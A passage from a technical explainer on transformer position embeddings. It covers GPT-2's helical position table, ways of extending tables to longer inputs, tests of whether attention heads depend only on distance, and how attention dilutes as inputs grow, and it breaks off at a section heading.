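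Smoothness also depends on the task. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer model with a position table to add numbers of 5 to 10 digits. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of its matrix, which had visible breaks between positions. The model was over 99% accurate on the trained lengths but only 8% to 33% accurate on numbers of one to four digits. They suspect that the lack of smoothness limits length generalization in arithmetic. Their evidence is thin because they compared only one such model with one rotary-encoding model, which also failed. Still, a table this uneven offers little basis for extrapolation.

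### Tables without a periodic pattern

Even among language models, the helix is not universal. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, calculated the cosine similarity between rows in several model families and plotted it against distance:

| Model | Similarity as distance grows |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Oscillates clearly |
| Galactica, 125M and 1.3B parameters | Oscillates |
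| Galactica, 6.7B | Closer to a simple decline |
| OPT, 350M | Oscillates much as in GPT-2 |
| OPT, 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B | No periodic pattern |
| CodeParrot, 110M | Oscillates, but differently from GPT-2 |
| CodeParrot, 1.5B | Differs from both the smaller CodeParrot and the GPT-2 of the same size |
| GPT-2 124M architecture, trained on neuroscience articles | Declines weakly for 450 places, dips below zero, then returns to zero |

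Galactica was trained on academic papers and CodeParrot on Python code. Size alone can't explain the differences, because the 350-million-parameter OPT model has the periodic pattern while smaller and larger OPT models lack it. Luo and Love also doubt that the waves reflect the structure of text, because the peaks fall at different distances in different models.

A simple decline doesn't rule out rotation, because the first half-turn of a very slow rotation would look the same. But a table that contains less than one turn provides little evidence about how the curve continues, so anyone using a method that relies on the helix needs to check their table first.

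### Why a helix suits relative distance

Much of language depends on relative position. A model may need to find the previous token whether it is at position 20 or 900. This is easiest if moving one place along the table always has the same effect:

$$p_{i+1} = A\,p_i + b$$

with the same matrix $A$ and vector $b$ for every $i$. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street works out what such fixed linear steps can do. It concerns encodings that act on queries and keys, but the algebra also applies to a table. Repeating a linear step can rotate a vector, make it grow or shrink exponentially, or make it drift in a straight line (or, more generally, along a polynomial). The post's example of drift is a frictionless hockey puck, whose position changes by the same amount every second.

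Exponential change in a component is implausible over a long table. Growing by 1% per position would multiply the component by about 21,000 over 1,000 positions, and shrinking by 1% would divide it by about 23,000. When rows have nearly constant norm, they can change mainly by rotation and slow drift, which together make a helix.

Now take only the rotating part of each row and let $R$ be the matrix that rotates it by one place. If a head's query-key matrix is $M = R^k$, then $M p_j = p_{j+k}$, so the position score is

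$$p_i^\top M p_j = p_i^\top p_{j+k} = r^2\cos(\omega(d - k)), \qquad d = i - j$$

This has a peak at $d = k$ for every query, so a single matrix implements "look back $k$ places" at every position, and different heads can use different values of $k$. A commenter on Yedidia's post suggested that this is the reason for the helix.

If the rows lay on a straight line, $p_j = c + j\,u$, the step would also be constant, but for any fixed query the position score would be a linear function of $j$. The score would always be highest at one end, either the nearest key or the first, so the head could prefer recent tokens but could not select the token exactly three places back. This is exact only without LayerNorm, which bends the line somewhat. Keeping 1,024 rows well separated on a straight line would also require some rows with very large norms. Another commenter similarly noted that the line has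 to curl up if the rows must stay both separate and close to the origin.

A slow rotation alone cannot select a single token. With a period of 500, the cosine falls by only 0.00008 from its peak to the next position. Even if the scaled score had an amplitude of 100, the target would receive just 0.8% more attention than its neighbours. A component with a period of 10 and an amplitude of 20 would give the target about 46 times as much attention as its neighbours, but its peaks would repeat every 10 positions. Selecting a single token therefore requires fast components, plus slower ones to distinguish between their repeated peaks.

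The helix makes distance-based scores possible, but $M$ does not have to produce them. A head's scores could depend only on the component along the drift direction $u_3$, and not on the rotation.

### Adding rows by copying

The simplest ways to extend a table reuse its existing rows. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) distinguishes methods that map a long input onto positions the model already supports from methods that widen the supported range. Copying and interpolation belong to the first group, and continuing the curve belongs to the second.

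The classic test of copying is *Longformer* (2020), which extended RoBERTa from 512 positions to 4,096. RoBERTa has no causal mask. Its training task is to fill in hidden tokens, using the text on both sides. The Longformer researchers filled the new rows either with random numbers or with repeated copies of the original 512 rows, and measured the model's error in bits per character (lower is better):

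| Configuration | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original RoBERTa, 512 positions | 1.846 | 1.496 |
| 4,096 positions, random new rows | 10.299 | 8.738 |
| 4,096 positions, copied rows | 1.957 | 1.597 |
| Copied rows, then training only the new rows | 1.850 | 1.504 |
| Copied rows, then training all weights for 65,000 updates | 1.705 | 1.358 |

Adding random rows ruined the model's performance, but adding copies of the existing rows restored most of it without any training. Longformer uses copying because many heads in BERT, a closely related model, attend to nearby tokens. Copying preserves the relations between neighbouring rows except where row 512 is followed by another copy of row 1.

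The result also depends on Longformer's restriction of attention to a window of 512 tokens, which means that a token hardly ever has two copies of the same row within reach. Suppose instead that a causal model uses full attention, and one of its heads looks back one place from position 600. That position has a copy of row 88, so the head's target is row 87, which occurs at both position 87 and position 599. The two position scores are identical, so, content aside, the head would divide its attention equally between the previous token and the one 513 places back.

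Training only the new rows, with RoBERTa's original weights frozen, brought the error almost down to the original model's. So the old weights could handle longer inputs once they had suitable rows. But the researchers found those rows by training on long inputs, which isn't an option for someone who wants to infer behaviour from the parameters alone.

*LongEmbed* (2024) applied newer versions of these methods to models that turn a text into a single vector for search. The recurrent positions method repeats the rows in order, as Longformer does. The grouped positions method gives each row to several consecutive tokens. Grouping avoids jumping from the last row back to the first in the middle of the input, but tokens in the same group get the same position vector, so the table no longer distinguishes their order.

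A cruder option is to reuse the table's last row for every additional token. The position score then can't distinguish between those tokens. In GPT-2, this would also mean copying the one row that was never trained. Singh and colleagues tried reusing the last row on their copying task, and accuracy stayed at chance.

### Interpolating between rows

Interpolation squeezes the longer input into the existing table. To make an input $s$ times as long fit, one divides each position number by $s$ and blends the two nearest rows whenever the result is not a whole number. The vector for position 7.25, for example, is

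$$0.75\,p_7 + 0.25\,p_8$$

Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of patches. Since 2020, developers fine-tuning these models on larger images have stretched the grid of position vectors to fit. This makes sense if the larger image shows the same kind of scene in more detail, because a patch halfway across is still halfway across. This reasoning doesn't apply to longer text, which contains more words but still has the previous word one token away.

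On a helix, the blended rows are very accurate. With a period of 500, a row halfway between two others is too close to the axis by about 0.002% of the radius. The problem is that stretching the table by a factor of $s$ to fit a longer input makes a head that looks back $k$ places along the table look back $ks$ tokens. When the input doubles in length, a previous-token head therefore attends most strongly to the token two places back.

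This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, who found that interpolating the table and rescaling the position numbers both left accuracy on longer inputs at 0.05 to 0.06, again about chance. They attribute this to the fact that both methods distort distances, which their task needs to be exact.

*Extending Input Contexts of Language Models through Training on Segmented Sequences* (2023) reports a much better result for pretrained language models with position tables. Interpolation without further training let them extrapolate to inputs five times the original length. These findings are compatible because exact copying depends on a single distance, while much of ordinary language prediction depends on which words are nearby. A head with a broad preference for recent tokens still has one after stretching. One should therefore check how narrow a head's positional preference is before assuming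 it will survive interpolation.

Interpolation without training may also work less well than interpolation followed by fine-tuning. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) notes that interpolation methods generally need some fine-tuning on longer inputs before models use the longer context effectively.

Interpolation also makes prediction harder because it changes the vector at nearly every position, including those that training covered. If $s = 2$, the token at position 300 gets a vector from around row 150 instead of row 300. We then need a new prediction even for the model's behaviour on the first 512 tokens of a long input. Adding rows at the end of the table avoids this in a causal model, because its outputs at the original positions don't change.

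Interpolation may also occur in models without a position table. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) extracted positional vectors from the activations of such models and found that methods for extending the context window interpolate these vectors, even though the methods change only the positional encoding.

### Continuing the curve

To keep the distances between tokens unchanged, one has to add rows beyond the end of the table. If the rows follow a fixed one-step map, one can estimate the map from the table and apply it repeatedly:

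1. Remove the rows that don't follow the pattern. For GPT-2, that means about the first 100 rows and the last one.
2. Project the remaining rows onto their leading principal components.
3. Choose the $A$ and $b$ that minimize the total of $\lVert p_{i+1} - A p_i - b \rVert^2$ over all pairs of neighbouring rows.
4. Repeat the fit without the last 200 rows or so, and check how well it predicts them.
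5. Start from the last reliable row and apply the map once for each new row.

The projection in step 2 prevents overfitting. With all 768 coordinates, each coordinate of the next row depends on 769 fitted numbers, and the table provides only 922 pairs of rows to estimate them from. With three principal components, each component of the next row depends on four fitted numbers. The projection also discards the small, fast components that precise heads may need, so it is worth trying several numbers of components in step 4.

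A smooth fit to a table's existing rows doesn't guarantee a sensible continuation. Song and Zhong prove that when positional averages change smoothly, a few slow cosine waves can approximate the similarities between them very closely. For a table with $T$ rows, these waves have the form $\cos((s - \tfrac12)(t-1)\pi/T)$. Beyond the end of the table, they all run backwards through their earlier values with the sign reversed, so they would give an absurd continuation despite fitting the existing rows well. The one-step map avoids this only because it assumes that every step works the same way, and step 4 tests that assumption.

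Small errors in the map accumulate. Irregularities in the rows tend to make a least-squares fit underestimate how much of each vector carries over to the next. If the fitted map shrinks the rotating part by 0.1% per step, only 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. Forcing that part of $A$ to be a pure rotation prevents this. Even a perfect helix is not a safe continuation, because its drift keeps increasing the norm past the end of the table. If the rotation has a radius of 1 and the drift runs from −1 to 1 over the table, extending the table to twice its length takes the drift to 3 and raises the norm from about 1.4 to 3.2. LayerNorm would then reduce the weight of content at those positions.

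An error in frequency accumulates over the added rows. Suppose the true period is 500 places, so each step turns the vector by 0.72 degrees, but the fitted frequency is 1% too high and gives 0.7272 degrees. After 1,000 added rows, the error is 7.2 degrees, or 10 places, so relative to the trained rows, the 1,000th added row is where the 1,010th should be. But neighbouring added rows are only 0.01 of a place too far apart, and rows 20 places apart are off by only 0.2 of a place.

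So the same extension can be good enough for one head and useless for another. A head that looks back a few places mostly compares added rows with each other, and these share nearly all of their error, which cancels in the comparison. A head that compares the end of a long input with its beginning is off by the full 10 places. For a component with a period of 20, that is half a turn, which changes the highest score into the lowest.

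Even 1% accuracy is hard to achieve. GPT-2's 923 usable rows would contain fewer than two turns of such a helix, so determining the frequency to within 1% would require measuring the total rotation over those rows to within about 7 degrees. This is plausible for a clean helix but doubtful for the less clean ones in Stanford's models. Copying and interpolation have also been tested on language models in published work, whereas the case for the one-step map rests mainly on the geometry of the table.

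### A bound that needs no continuation rule

Without any rule for the curve, one can still limit how large a position score could be. The largest singular value of $M$, written $\lVert M \rVert$, is the most that $M$ can stretch any vector. It follows that

$$\lvert p_i^\top M p_j \rvert \leq \lVert p_i \rVert\,\lVert M \rVert\,\lVert p_j \rVert$$

The new rows can point in any direction, as long as we know or can limit their norms. For example, if all rows have norm 3 and $\lVert M \rVert = 2$, the position score is always between −18 and 18, or between −2.25 and 2.25 after GPT-2's division by 8. The position score alone can then make one key's attention weight at most $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, times another's. If a head's token terms differ by much more than 4.5 after the same division, they will outweigh the position score at any length. A query bias adds a separate positional term that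 needs its own limit.

LayerNorm gives a bound that doesn't even require the norms. Centring a vector with $n$ entries and dividing it by its standard deviation leaves it with a norm of at most $\sqrt{n}$. If $M is built from the folded weights, the score without its bias terms therefore lies between $-n\lVert M \rVert$ and $n\lVert M \rVert$, whatever row one adds. For GPT-2 small, $n = 768$, so this range is often too wide to be useful.

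Assuming that new rows stay in the few directions that the trained rows occupy can sometimes tighten the first bound. The bound then depends only on how $M$ acts on those directions, where its largest singular value may be smaller. The improvement varies by head. Song and Zhong found that in many heads, a large part of $M$ is concentrated in about 20 leading positional directions, so the tighter bound may be hardly any lower for those heads.

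## Testing whether a head responds only to distance

A first-layer head that attends to the previous token from position 40 might do something different from position 900. Before carrying its behaviour over to unseen positions, one has to check that its position scores depend only on the distance between query and key. This property, translation invariance, means that moving both positions by the same number of places $\Delta$ leaves the score unchanged:

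$$p_i^\top M p_j = p_{i+\Delta}^\top M p_{j+\Delta}$$

A head that responds only to distance can be described by one score per distance. GPT-2 small's causal mask allows 524,800 pairs of query and key positions, but only 1,024 distances. The score for query 40 and key 30 would also hold for query 1,000 and key 990, and for any two positions 10 apart in rows added to the position table, if those rows continue the table's pattern.

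### Constant diagonals

If $P$ is the position table, with one row per position, then $S = P M P^\top$ contains every position score $S_{ij} = p_i^\top M p_j$. All pairs at the same distance lie on one diagonal of $S$, so translation invariance holds exactly when every diagonal is constant. Under a causal mask, only the main diagonal and those below it matter.

Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, so Huang, Yang and colleagues measure how far a head departs from it. They average the scores at each distance, then take the mean squared difference between the individual scores and these averages. For $N$ positions:

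$$\bar S_d = \frac{1}{N-d}\sum_{i=d+1}^{N} S_{i,\,i-d}, \qquad V = \frac{2}{N(N+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\left(S_{ij}-\bar S_{i-j}\right)^2$$

They call $V$ the offset variance. As an example, take four positions with these scores:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | | | |
| Query 2 | 6 | 1 | | |
| Query 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | |
| Query 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

At distance 1 the scores are 6, 5 and 4. Their average is 5, so the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1. The other diagonals are constant and add nothing. With 10 pairs in total, $V = 2/10 = 0.2$.

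$V$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score quadruples it. It also gives little information about long distances, because few pairs are that far apart. In GPT-2's table, only 24 pairs are 1,000 places apart, and the longest distance has a single pair, so the scores at that distance can't vary.

*The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Wennberg and Henter, 2021) uses $R^2$, the share of the variance between entries that the best-fitting matrix with constant diagonals explains. This measure doesn't depend on scale, and for the ten scores above it is 0.94. However, $R^2$ can be low for a head that ignores position, because such a head has hardly any variance to explain and most of it may be noise. An offset variance near zero identifies such a head, so both measures are worth calculating.

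### What a helix requires of the query-key matrix

A helical table does not guarantee constant diagonals. Take one rotating component with radius 1, so that $p_i = (\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$, and let $M$ have the entries $a, b$ in its first row and $c, e$ in its second. Multiplying out gives

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{a+e}{2}\cos\omega d + \tfrac{c-b}{2}\sin\omega d + \tfrac{a-e}{2}\cos\omega(i+j) + \tfrac{b+c}{2}\sin\omega(i+j)$$

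The first two terms depend only on the distance $d = i - j$, but the last two depend on the sum of the positions. The last two vanish only if $a = e$ and $b = -c$, which makes $M$ a rotation combined with a scaling. If $M$ uses only the first coordinate ($a = 1$ and the other entries are zero), the score has two equally weighted terms, one depending on the distance and the other on the sum. *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention* (2021) proves a related result, that under certain constraints the product of two projected position vectors depends only on their relative position.

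The drift along the helix's axis can break translation invariance too. If $M$ compares the drift of the query with the drift of the key, the score contains a multiple of $ij$, and

$$ij = i(i-d) = i^2 - id$$

The softmax cancels $i^2$, which is the same for every key. What remains is a penalty of $i$ per step of distance, so the head's preference for near tokens gets stronger further along the table. (With a negative coefficient, its preference for far tokens would.)

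### Differences that cannot affect attention

The position scores may include a term $g(i)$ that depends only on the query position. The softmax cancels this term, but the offset variance includes it. If the distance-1 scores in the four-position example were 5, 5 and 5, $V$ would be 0. Adding 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four rows would then raise $V$ to 0.75, well above the original 0.2, without changing any attention weights.

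The simplest way to remove such a term is to subtract each row's main-diagonal score from the whole row. If $S_{ij} = f(i-j) + g(i)$, then

$$S_{ij} - S_{ii} = f(i-j) - f(0)$$

and the diagonals are constant again. But one unusual value of $S_{ii}$ then distorts its entire row. A least-squares fit of $f(i-j) + g(i)$ to the scores is more robust. One can calculate it by subtracting the average of each diagonal, then the average of each row from what is left, and repeating both steps until nothing changes. The mean square of the remainder is a corrected offset variance. (Subtracting the row averages only once isn't enough, because rows of different lengths have different averages even in a perfectly invariant head.)

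The correction gives 0 in the example with $V = 0.75$. In the example with scores of 6, 5 and 4, it lowers 0.2 to about 0.11, because a row term can account for part of the decline.

The correction matters for GPT-2 because Kamoda and colleagues found a nearly linear position bias, $u^\top p_j$, in that model. This bias acts as a distance penalty, but it changes along every diagonal, so it would fail the uncorrected test. A test of everything positional in a first-layer head should add the position bias to $S$ before removing the row term.

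### Position scores in trained models

Huang, Yang and colleagues measured the offset variance in five small transformers that had generalized well to longer inputs, and in GPT-2 small. They fixed each LayerNorm divisor at its average over about 240,000 tokens for the small models and 400,000 for GPT-2. Their figures therefore leave out any effect of the token or position on the divisor. They describe these heads individually:

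| Model | Offset variance | Position scores |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.001 | Uniform |
| Small transformer | 0.098 | About 2 at even distances and −1.5 at odd distances |
| Small transformer | 8.39 | High at short and very long distances, low in between |
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 | Close to uniform |
| GPT-2 small | 66.0, 87.9 and 142.1 (three heads) | High at short distances and at around 300 |

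Most heads in the small models had an offset variance near zero. The head that tracks the parity of the distance comes from a model whose task requires attention to tokens at even distances. Its scores vary widely from key to key, but they follow the same pattern from every query, so its offset variance is small.

The head with an offset variance of 8.39 is in the first layer of a model that copies strings in which no token occurs twice. To test whether the variation mattered, Huang, Yang and colleagues took windows of 50 consecutive rows at five offsets from 0 to 160, and applied the causal mask and softmax to the position scores in each window. At every offset, about 0.8 of the attention went to the previous token. The softmax cancels any term that depends only on the query, so this check avoids the problem described above.

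However, a window of 50 rows contains no distance above 49, so the check can't show what happens at the very long distances where this head's scores rise again. A query late in a long input could in principle divide its attention between the previous token and tokens near the beginning. The model generalized well, so the second rise evidently did little harm at the lengths tested, but one would want to evaluate the softmax over the full input before relying on this head.

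For the GPT-2 head with the highest offset variance, 142.1, attention within windows of 128 rows stayed on a band of short distances of about the same width at every offset, except very close to the start of the table. That variance means a typical deviation of about 12, or 1.5 after GPT-2's division by 8, and a difference of 1.5 changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of 4.4. The band therefore persists despite some fairly large irregularities. But a window of 128 rows is too short to include the second peak at distance 300, which is only approximately constant along its diagonals and changes near the ends of the table. GPT-2's position bias may suppress that peak, as it suppresses the waves in the heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss.

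Earlier evidence comes from models without a causal mask. Wennberg and Henter calculated the dot products between all pairs of rows in the position tables of several language models, without a query-key matrix. The diagonals were closer to constant in newer, better-performing models than in older ones. In ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, $R^2$ rose with longer training, and versions with higher $R^2$ tended to do better on language tasks. BERT's table showed irregularities beyond position 128, which Wennberg and Henter attribute to undertraining. A break in otherwise constant diagonals can therefore reveal which rows are poorly trained.

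They also tested all 12 first-layer heads of an ALBERT model, using the average token embedding in place of real tokens. The resulting matrices were approximately constant along each diagonal too, and several heads peaked at short distances.

Approximately constant diagonals don't show that a model would work as well with exactly constant ones. Wennberg and Henter tried something close to this by removing ALBERT's position table and adding a smooth function of distance to the attention scores instead, with its starting values fitted to the original heads. After fine-tuning on each task, the results were mixed:

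| Task | With position table | No position information | Distance functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 81.6 |
| Classifying sentiment (SST-2) | 92.9 | 85.1 | 86.0 |

The functions recovered just over half of the loss on the first task but little on the second. ALBERT had learned to use its table during pretraining, which put the replacement at a disadvantage, so these results don't show how much absolute position matters to the model.

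The result is clearer for a small copying model. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained the model on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They then replaced one head's position-score matrix with an exact rule, "attend one place back", and separate rules for special tokens such as separators. A simplified program containing this rule matched the original model's predictions on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens.

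Huang, Yang and colleagues conjecture that training can produce translation invariance without enforcing it when the task itself doesn't depend on absolute position. Random offsets guarantee this independence in the tasks their small models learn. It roughly holds in language too, because grammar works the same way throughout a document, except perhaps at the beginning. They have no proof that training favours translation-invariant solutions, so each head has to be checked.

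### Two heads that swap roles

Huang, Yang and colleagues construct a model that shows what can go wrong without translation invariance. The model has to find earlier copies of the current token and predict what followed them. At each position, a first-layer head has to store the identity of the previous token, so that a second-layer head can find the positions where this stored token matches the current one.

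The constructed model has two first-layer heads, here called A and B. In a table of 100 rows, they would work like this:

| Position of the query | Head A attends | Head B attends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 1 place back | 2 places back |
| 26–75 | 1 place back | 1 place back |
| 76–100 | 2 places back | 1 place back |

In the second layer, queries up to position 75 use what A stored, and later queries use what B stored. (The formulas printed in the proof have this switch the other way round, which would make the model fail on short inputs as well.)

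On inputs of at most 50 tokens, the model is correct at every offset, because a query at position 76 or later can attend no further back than position 27, and B is correct from position 26 onwards. On a 100-token input, a query at position 80 also attends to positions 1 to 25, where B stored the wrong token, so the model counts tokens that came two places after a match as if they had come directly after it. Testing every possible input of up to 50 tokens at every offset would not reveal this error.

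The offset variance hardly reveals the change either. In the construction, each head scores its target 2 and everything else 0, so its offset variance is about 0.03, less than the harmless parity head's 0.098. Only one score in each row is nonzero, so the average over 5,050 pairs is tiny even though each head has the wrong target in about a quarter of the table. $R^2$ is a much clearer warning, at about 0.6 for both heads. Plotting the scores at distance 1 against query position would show where the change occurs. So the individual diagonals are worth checking even when the offset variance is low, especially in a head with a single narrow peak.

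### Constant diagonals at distances that never occurred

Even exactly constant diagonals guarantee only that each distance has the same score everywhere in the table. They place no restriction on what that score is at long distances. Suppose a head has the position score

$$f(d) = 600\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi(d-1)}{50}\right)$$

and that content doesn't affect its attention. Its offset variance is exactly zero. In a 30-token input, the previous token scores 600, and its closest competitors are the current token and the token two places back, which both score 4.7 less. The previous token therefore gets about 0.98 of the attention from the last position. But the cosine repeats every 50 places. From query position 120, the tokens at distances 1, 51 and 101 all score 600, and each gets about 0.33.

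Training on inputs of up to 50 tokens would not prevent this, because no two tokens in them are more than 49 places apart. At position 51, the head gives the previous token 0.97 of its attention. At position 52, it can attend to a token 51 places back for the first time, and the previous token's share drops to 0.49. In any test on 51 or fewer tokens, the head would look like a reliable previous-token head. Someone with the parameters could calculate $f(51)$ and predict the failure, including the position where it begins, without running the model.

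A slower wave can break the tie. Adding $25\cos(2\pi(d-1)/500)$ to the score lowers the score at distance 51 by 4.8 relative to distance 1, so the previous token again gets about 0.97 of the attention from position 120. An approximation that keeps only the strongest wave could therefore predict a failure that the full scores would not produce.

Repeating scores are sometimes correct. The parity head's scores repeat every two positions, and its task requires them to keep repeating on longer inputs. We therefore need to know what the head is for before we can judge whether $f$ behaves well at unseen distances.

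Huang, Yang and colleagues also tested which functions of distance extend correctly, without further help, to distances longer than those in training. They took 200 random position vectors and random query and key matrices, and trained them directly to reproduce a chosen function of distance, with no tokens or other layers. They trained on windows of 50 positions at random offsets and tested on windows of up to 150. Most of the functions had only two values, 0 and about 7.8.

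| Where the target function is high | Continuation to longer windows |
|---|---|
| At one short distance, or at all distances below a limit | Good with 256-entry vectors |
| At regular intervals | Good with 32-entry vectors |
| At all distances above a limit, or at prime distances | Poor |
| At one distance and also at regular intervals | Poor |

A likely explanation is that vectors with few entries cannot differ much from one another, so a pattern that repeats within 50 places tends to go on repeating. Random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular to each other. Huang, Yang and colleagues prove that, under one plausible random initialization, the position score of two different positions has an average square of $1/n$ for vectors with $n$ entries, so its typical size is about 0.06 when $n = 256$. If training leaves the scores at unseen distances near this level, a head that attends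 only to near tokens will correctly ignore far ones. But these experiments fitted position scores alone, and a trained model's scores at unseen distances may be much larger, so it is safer to calculate them than to assume they are small.

### Averaging neighbouring rows

The tests so far describe a head's position scores but not how much the model relies on them. In a relevant experiment, Yedidia, who described GPT-2's helix, replaced each group of 5, 10 or 20 neighbouring rows in GPT-2 small's table with the group's average. The averaged table, like the grouped positions in *LongEmbed*, does not distinguish the order of tokens within a group.

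GPT-2's output hardly changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. After a series of examples asking it to repeat a string, the model still gave the correct first word a probability of over 99%, both for "apple orange" and for "orange apple". The main previous-token heads, in the third, fourth and fifth layers, also attended almost exactly as before.

Averaging the table in groups of 10 reduces the radius of a rotation with a period of 500 places by less than 0.1%, but completely removes a rotation with a period of 10. So most heads apparently don't need the short-period components, at least on the prompts Yedidia used.

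When a reader asked about the first two layers, Yedidia posted plots for every head. After a quick look, Yedidia reported that the averaging made little difference to most heads but mattered for heads 4 and 7 in the first layer (counting from 0). Head 7 best picks out common two-token sequences, so it makes sense that it would need to tell neighbouring positions apart. A continuation of the table that gets only the slow helix right would probably not be good enough for these two heads.

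The previous-token heads survived because they do not depend only on the table's rows. Earlier layers also produce position information, partly from the causal mask. When Yedidia averaged the position-dependent part of the activations just before a previous-token head in the third layer, the head's attention pattern broke down. The same change just before the strongest previous-token head, in the fifth layer, did little damage, because that head mostly uses what the earlier previous-token heads have written to the residual stream. For these later heads, $p_i^\top M p_j$ includes only the position information that reaches the head directly from the table, so neither constant nor irregular diagonals establish whether the head responds only to distance.

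## Predicting how attention spreads over longer inputs

A head whose position scores depend only on distance can still behave differently on a long input. Each new token adds a positive term to the softmax's denominator. Unless the new keys score very low, the old ones lose attention even though their own scores stay the same.

### The weight on a single target

Suppose a head looks for one key, the target, which scores $m$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ keys. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the other scores to zero. The target's attention weight is then

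$$a = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n - 1}$$

The target's attention weight falls to one half when the input length $n$ reaches $e^m + 1$.

| Margin $m$ | Weight at 128 tokens | At 1,024 | At 8,192 | Length at which the weight is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 56 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 2,982 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 162,756 |

Each extra unit of margin multiplies the half-attention length by about 2.7.

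Competing keys rarely have equal scores. The formula stays exact if $m$ is the target's score minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{s_j}$ over the other keys. The highest scores contribute most to this average. If the other keys' scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the logarithm of the average is about $\mu + \sigma^2/2$. A target that scores 10 above the mean, with $\sigma = 2$, therefore has a margin of 8. Ignoring the spread would put the half-attention length at 22,000 tokens instead of 3,000.

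Whether the output becomes wrong as attention spreads depends on what the other tokens contribute. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs two models that report whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. In one, the head takes a weighted vote, with weight $e^c$ on the first symbol and 1 on every other token. The model is right on every string if $e^c > n - 1$. Beyond that length, the 0s outvote the first symbol in a string that has a 1 followed only by 0s, so errors become possible exactly at the half-attention length. In the other model, the tokens after the first have values of exactly zero, so the answer is always correct, although the model's confidence falls as strings get longer.

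Trained models resembled the first construction. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them at length 1,000. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first symbol received in the test, and the models trained at length 10 hardly did better than guessing.

### Reading the margin from the weights

For a first-layer head that selects by distance and ignores content, the position scores give the answer directly. If $f(d)$ is the score at distance $d$, including any position bias and the division by a constant, the weight on the key $k$ places back is

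$$a = \frac{e^{f(k)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{n-1} e^{f(d)}}$$

One can evaluate this for increasing $n$ until it drops below one half.

If the head selects by content, the margin depends on which tokens compete. To estimate it for a given query, one can calculate the content score of every vocabulary item, average the exponentials of those scores weighted by token frequency, and subtract the logarithm of that average from the target's score. In head 1 of GPT-2's first layer, a copy of the query token can have a margin of 12.5, which gives a half-attention length of about 268,000 tokens. Dilution would hardly affect such a target within GPT-2's 1,024 positions.

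One can bound the margin without knowing the target. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) show that the spread $\delta$ between a head's highest and lowest scores is at most twice the product of four quantities: the largest singular value of the query matrix, that of the key matrix, the norm of the query's input vector and the largest norm among the keys' input vectors. With $n$ keys, no attention weight can then exceed $e^\delta/(e^\delta + n - 1)$. They also prove that if a transformer has a finite set of possible input vectors, $\delta$ has a bound that does not depend on input length, so every attention weight falls towards zero as the input grows. Adding rows to a position table indefinitely breaks the finiteness assumption, but the proof still holds if the input vectors stay within a bounded region.

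On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the heads of Gemma 2B, an open Google model, had modest spreads, averaging 5.69 and ranging from 2.28 to 14.78. A head with the average spread could give no key more than 7% of its attention at 4,000 tokens, while the head with the largest spread could still give a single key half of its attention at 2.6 million tokens.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head model to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6% at 16 items, 81.3% at 256, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. The items came from the same distribution at every size, so larger sets also contained more items close to the largest, and the margin probably shrank while the number of keys grew.

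### Positional kernels

Most heads in a language model don't have a single target. A more general description starts from the attention a head would pay to each position if every token had the same content. This is its positional kernel. Leaving out LayerNorm's divisor, the part of a first-layer score that involves the key's position is

$$\phi_{ij} = x_i^\top M p_j + u^\top p_j$$

and the kernel is its softmax:

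$$\kappa_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\phi_{ij})}{\sum_{k \leq i}\exp(\phi_{ik})}$$

If $c_{ij}$ is the exponential of the rest of the score, which depends on the key's token, then

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\kappa_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{\sum_{k \leq i}\kappa_{ik}\,c_{ik}}$$

In GPT-2 small, the kernel's shape changes little from one query token to another.

The effective token count measures how widely a kernel spreads:

$$\mathrm{ETC}_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j \leq i}\kappa_{ij}^2}$$

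A kernel that is uniform over 50 keys and zero elsewhere has a count of 50. GPT-2 small's first layer contains three types of kernel:

| Kernel | Heads (counting from 0) | Effective token count |
|---|---|---|
| Local, concentrated on roughly the last five tokens | 3, 4, 7 | Low |
| Slowly decaying | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Intermediate |
| Near uniform | 5, 11 | Close to the input length |

Heads that attend to similar content can have different kernels. Heads 1, 5 and 10 all attend to earlier copies of the query token, but heads 1 and 10 attend more to nearby copies, while head 5 attends almost equally to copies at any distance.

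The kernel also generalizes the formula for a single target. If the target has kernel weight $\kappa$, and $m$ is its content advantage over the kernel-weighted average of the other keys, its attention is

$$a = \frac{\kappa\,e^m}{\kappa\,e^m + 1 - \kappa}$$

With a uniform kernel, $\kappa = 1/n$ and the earlier formula returns. Dilution therefore depends on how fast $\kappa$ falls as the input grows.

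### What each type does as the input grows

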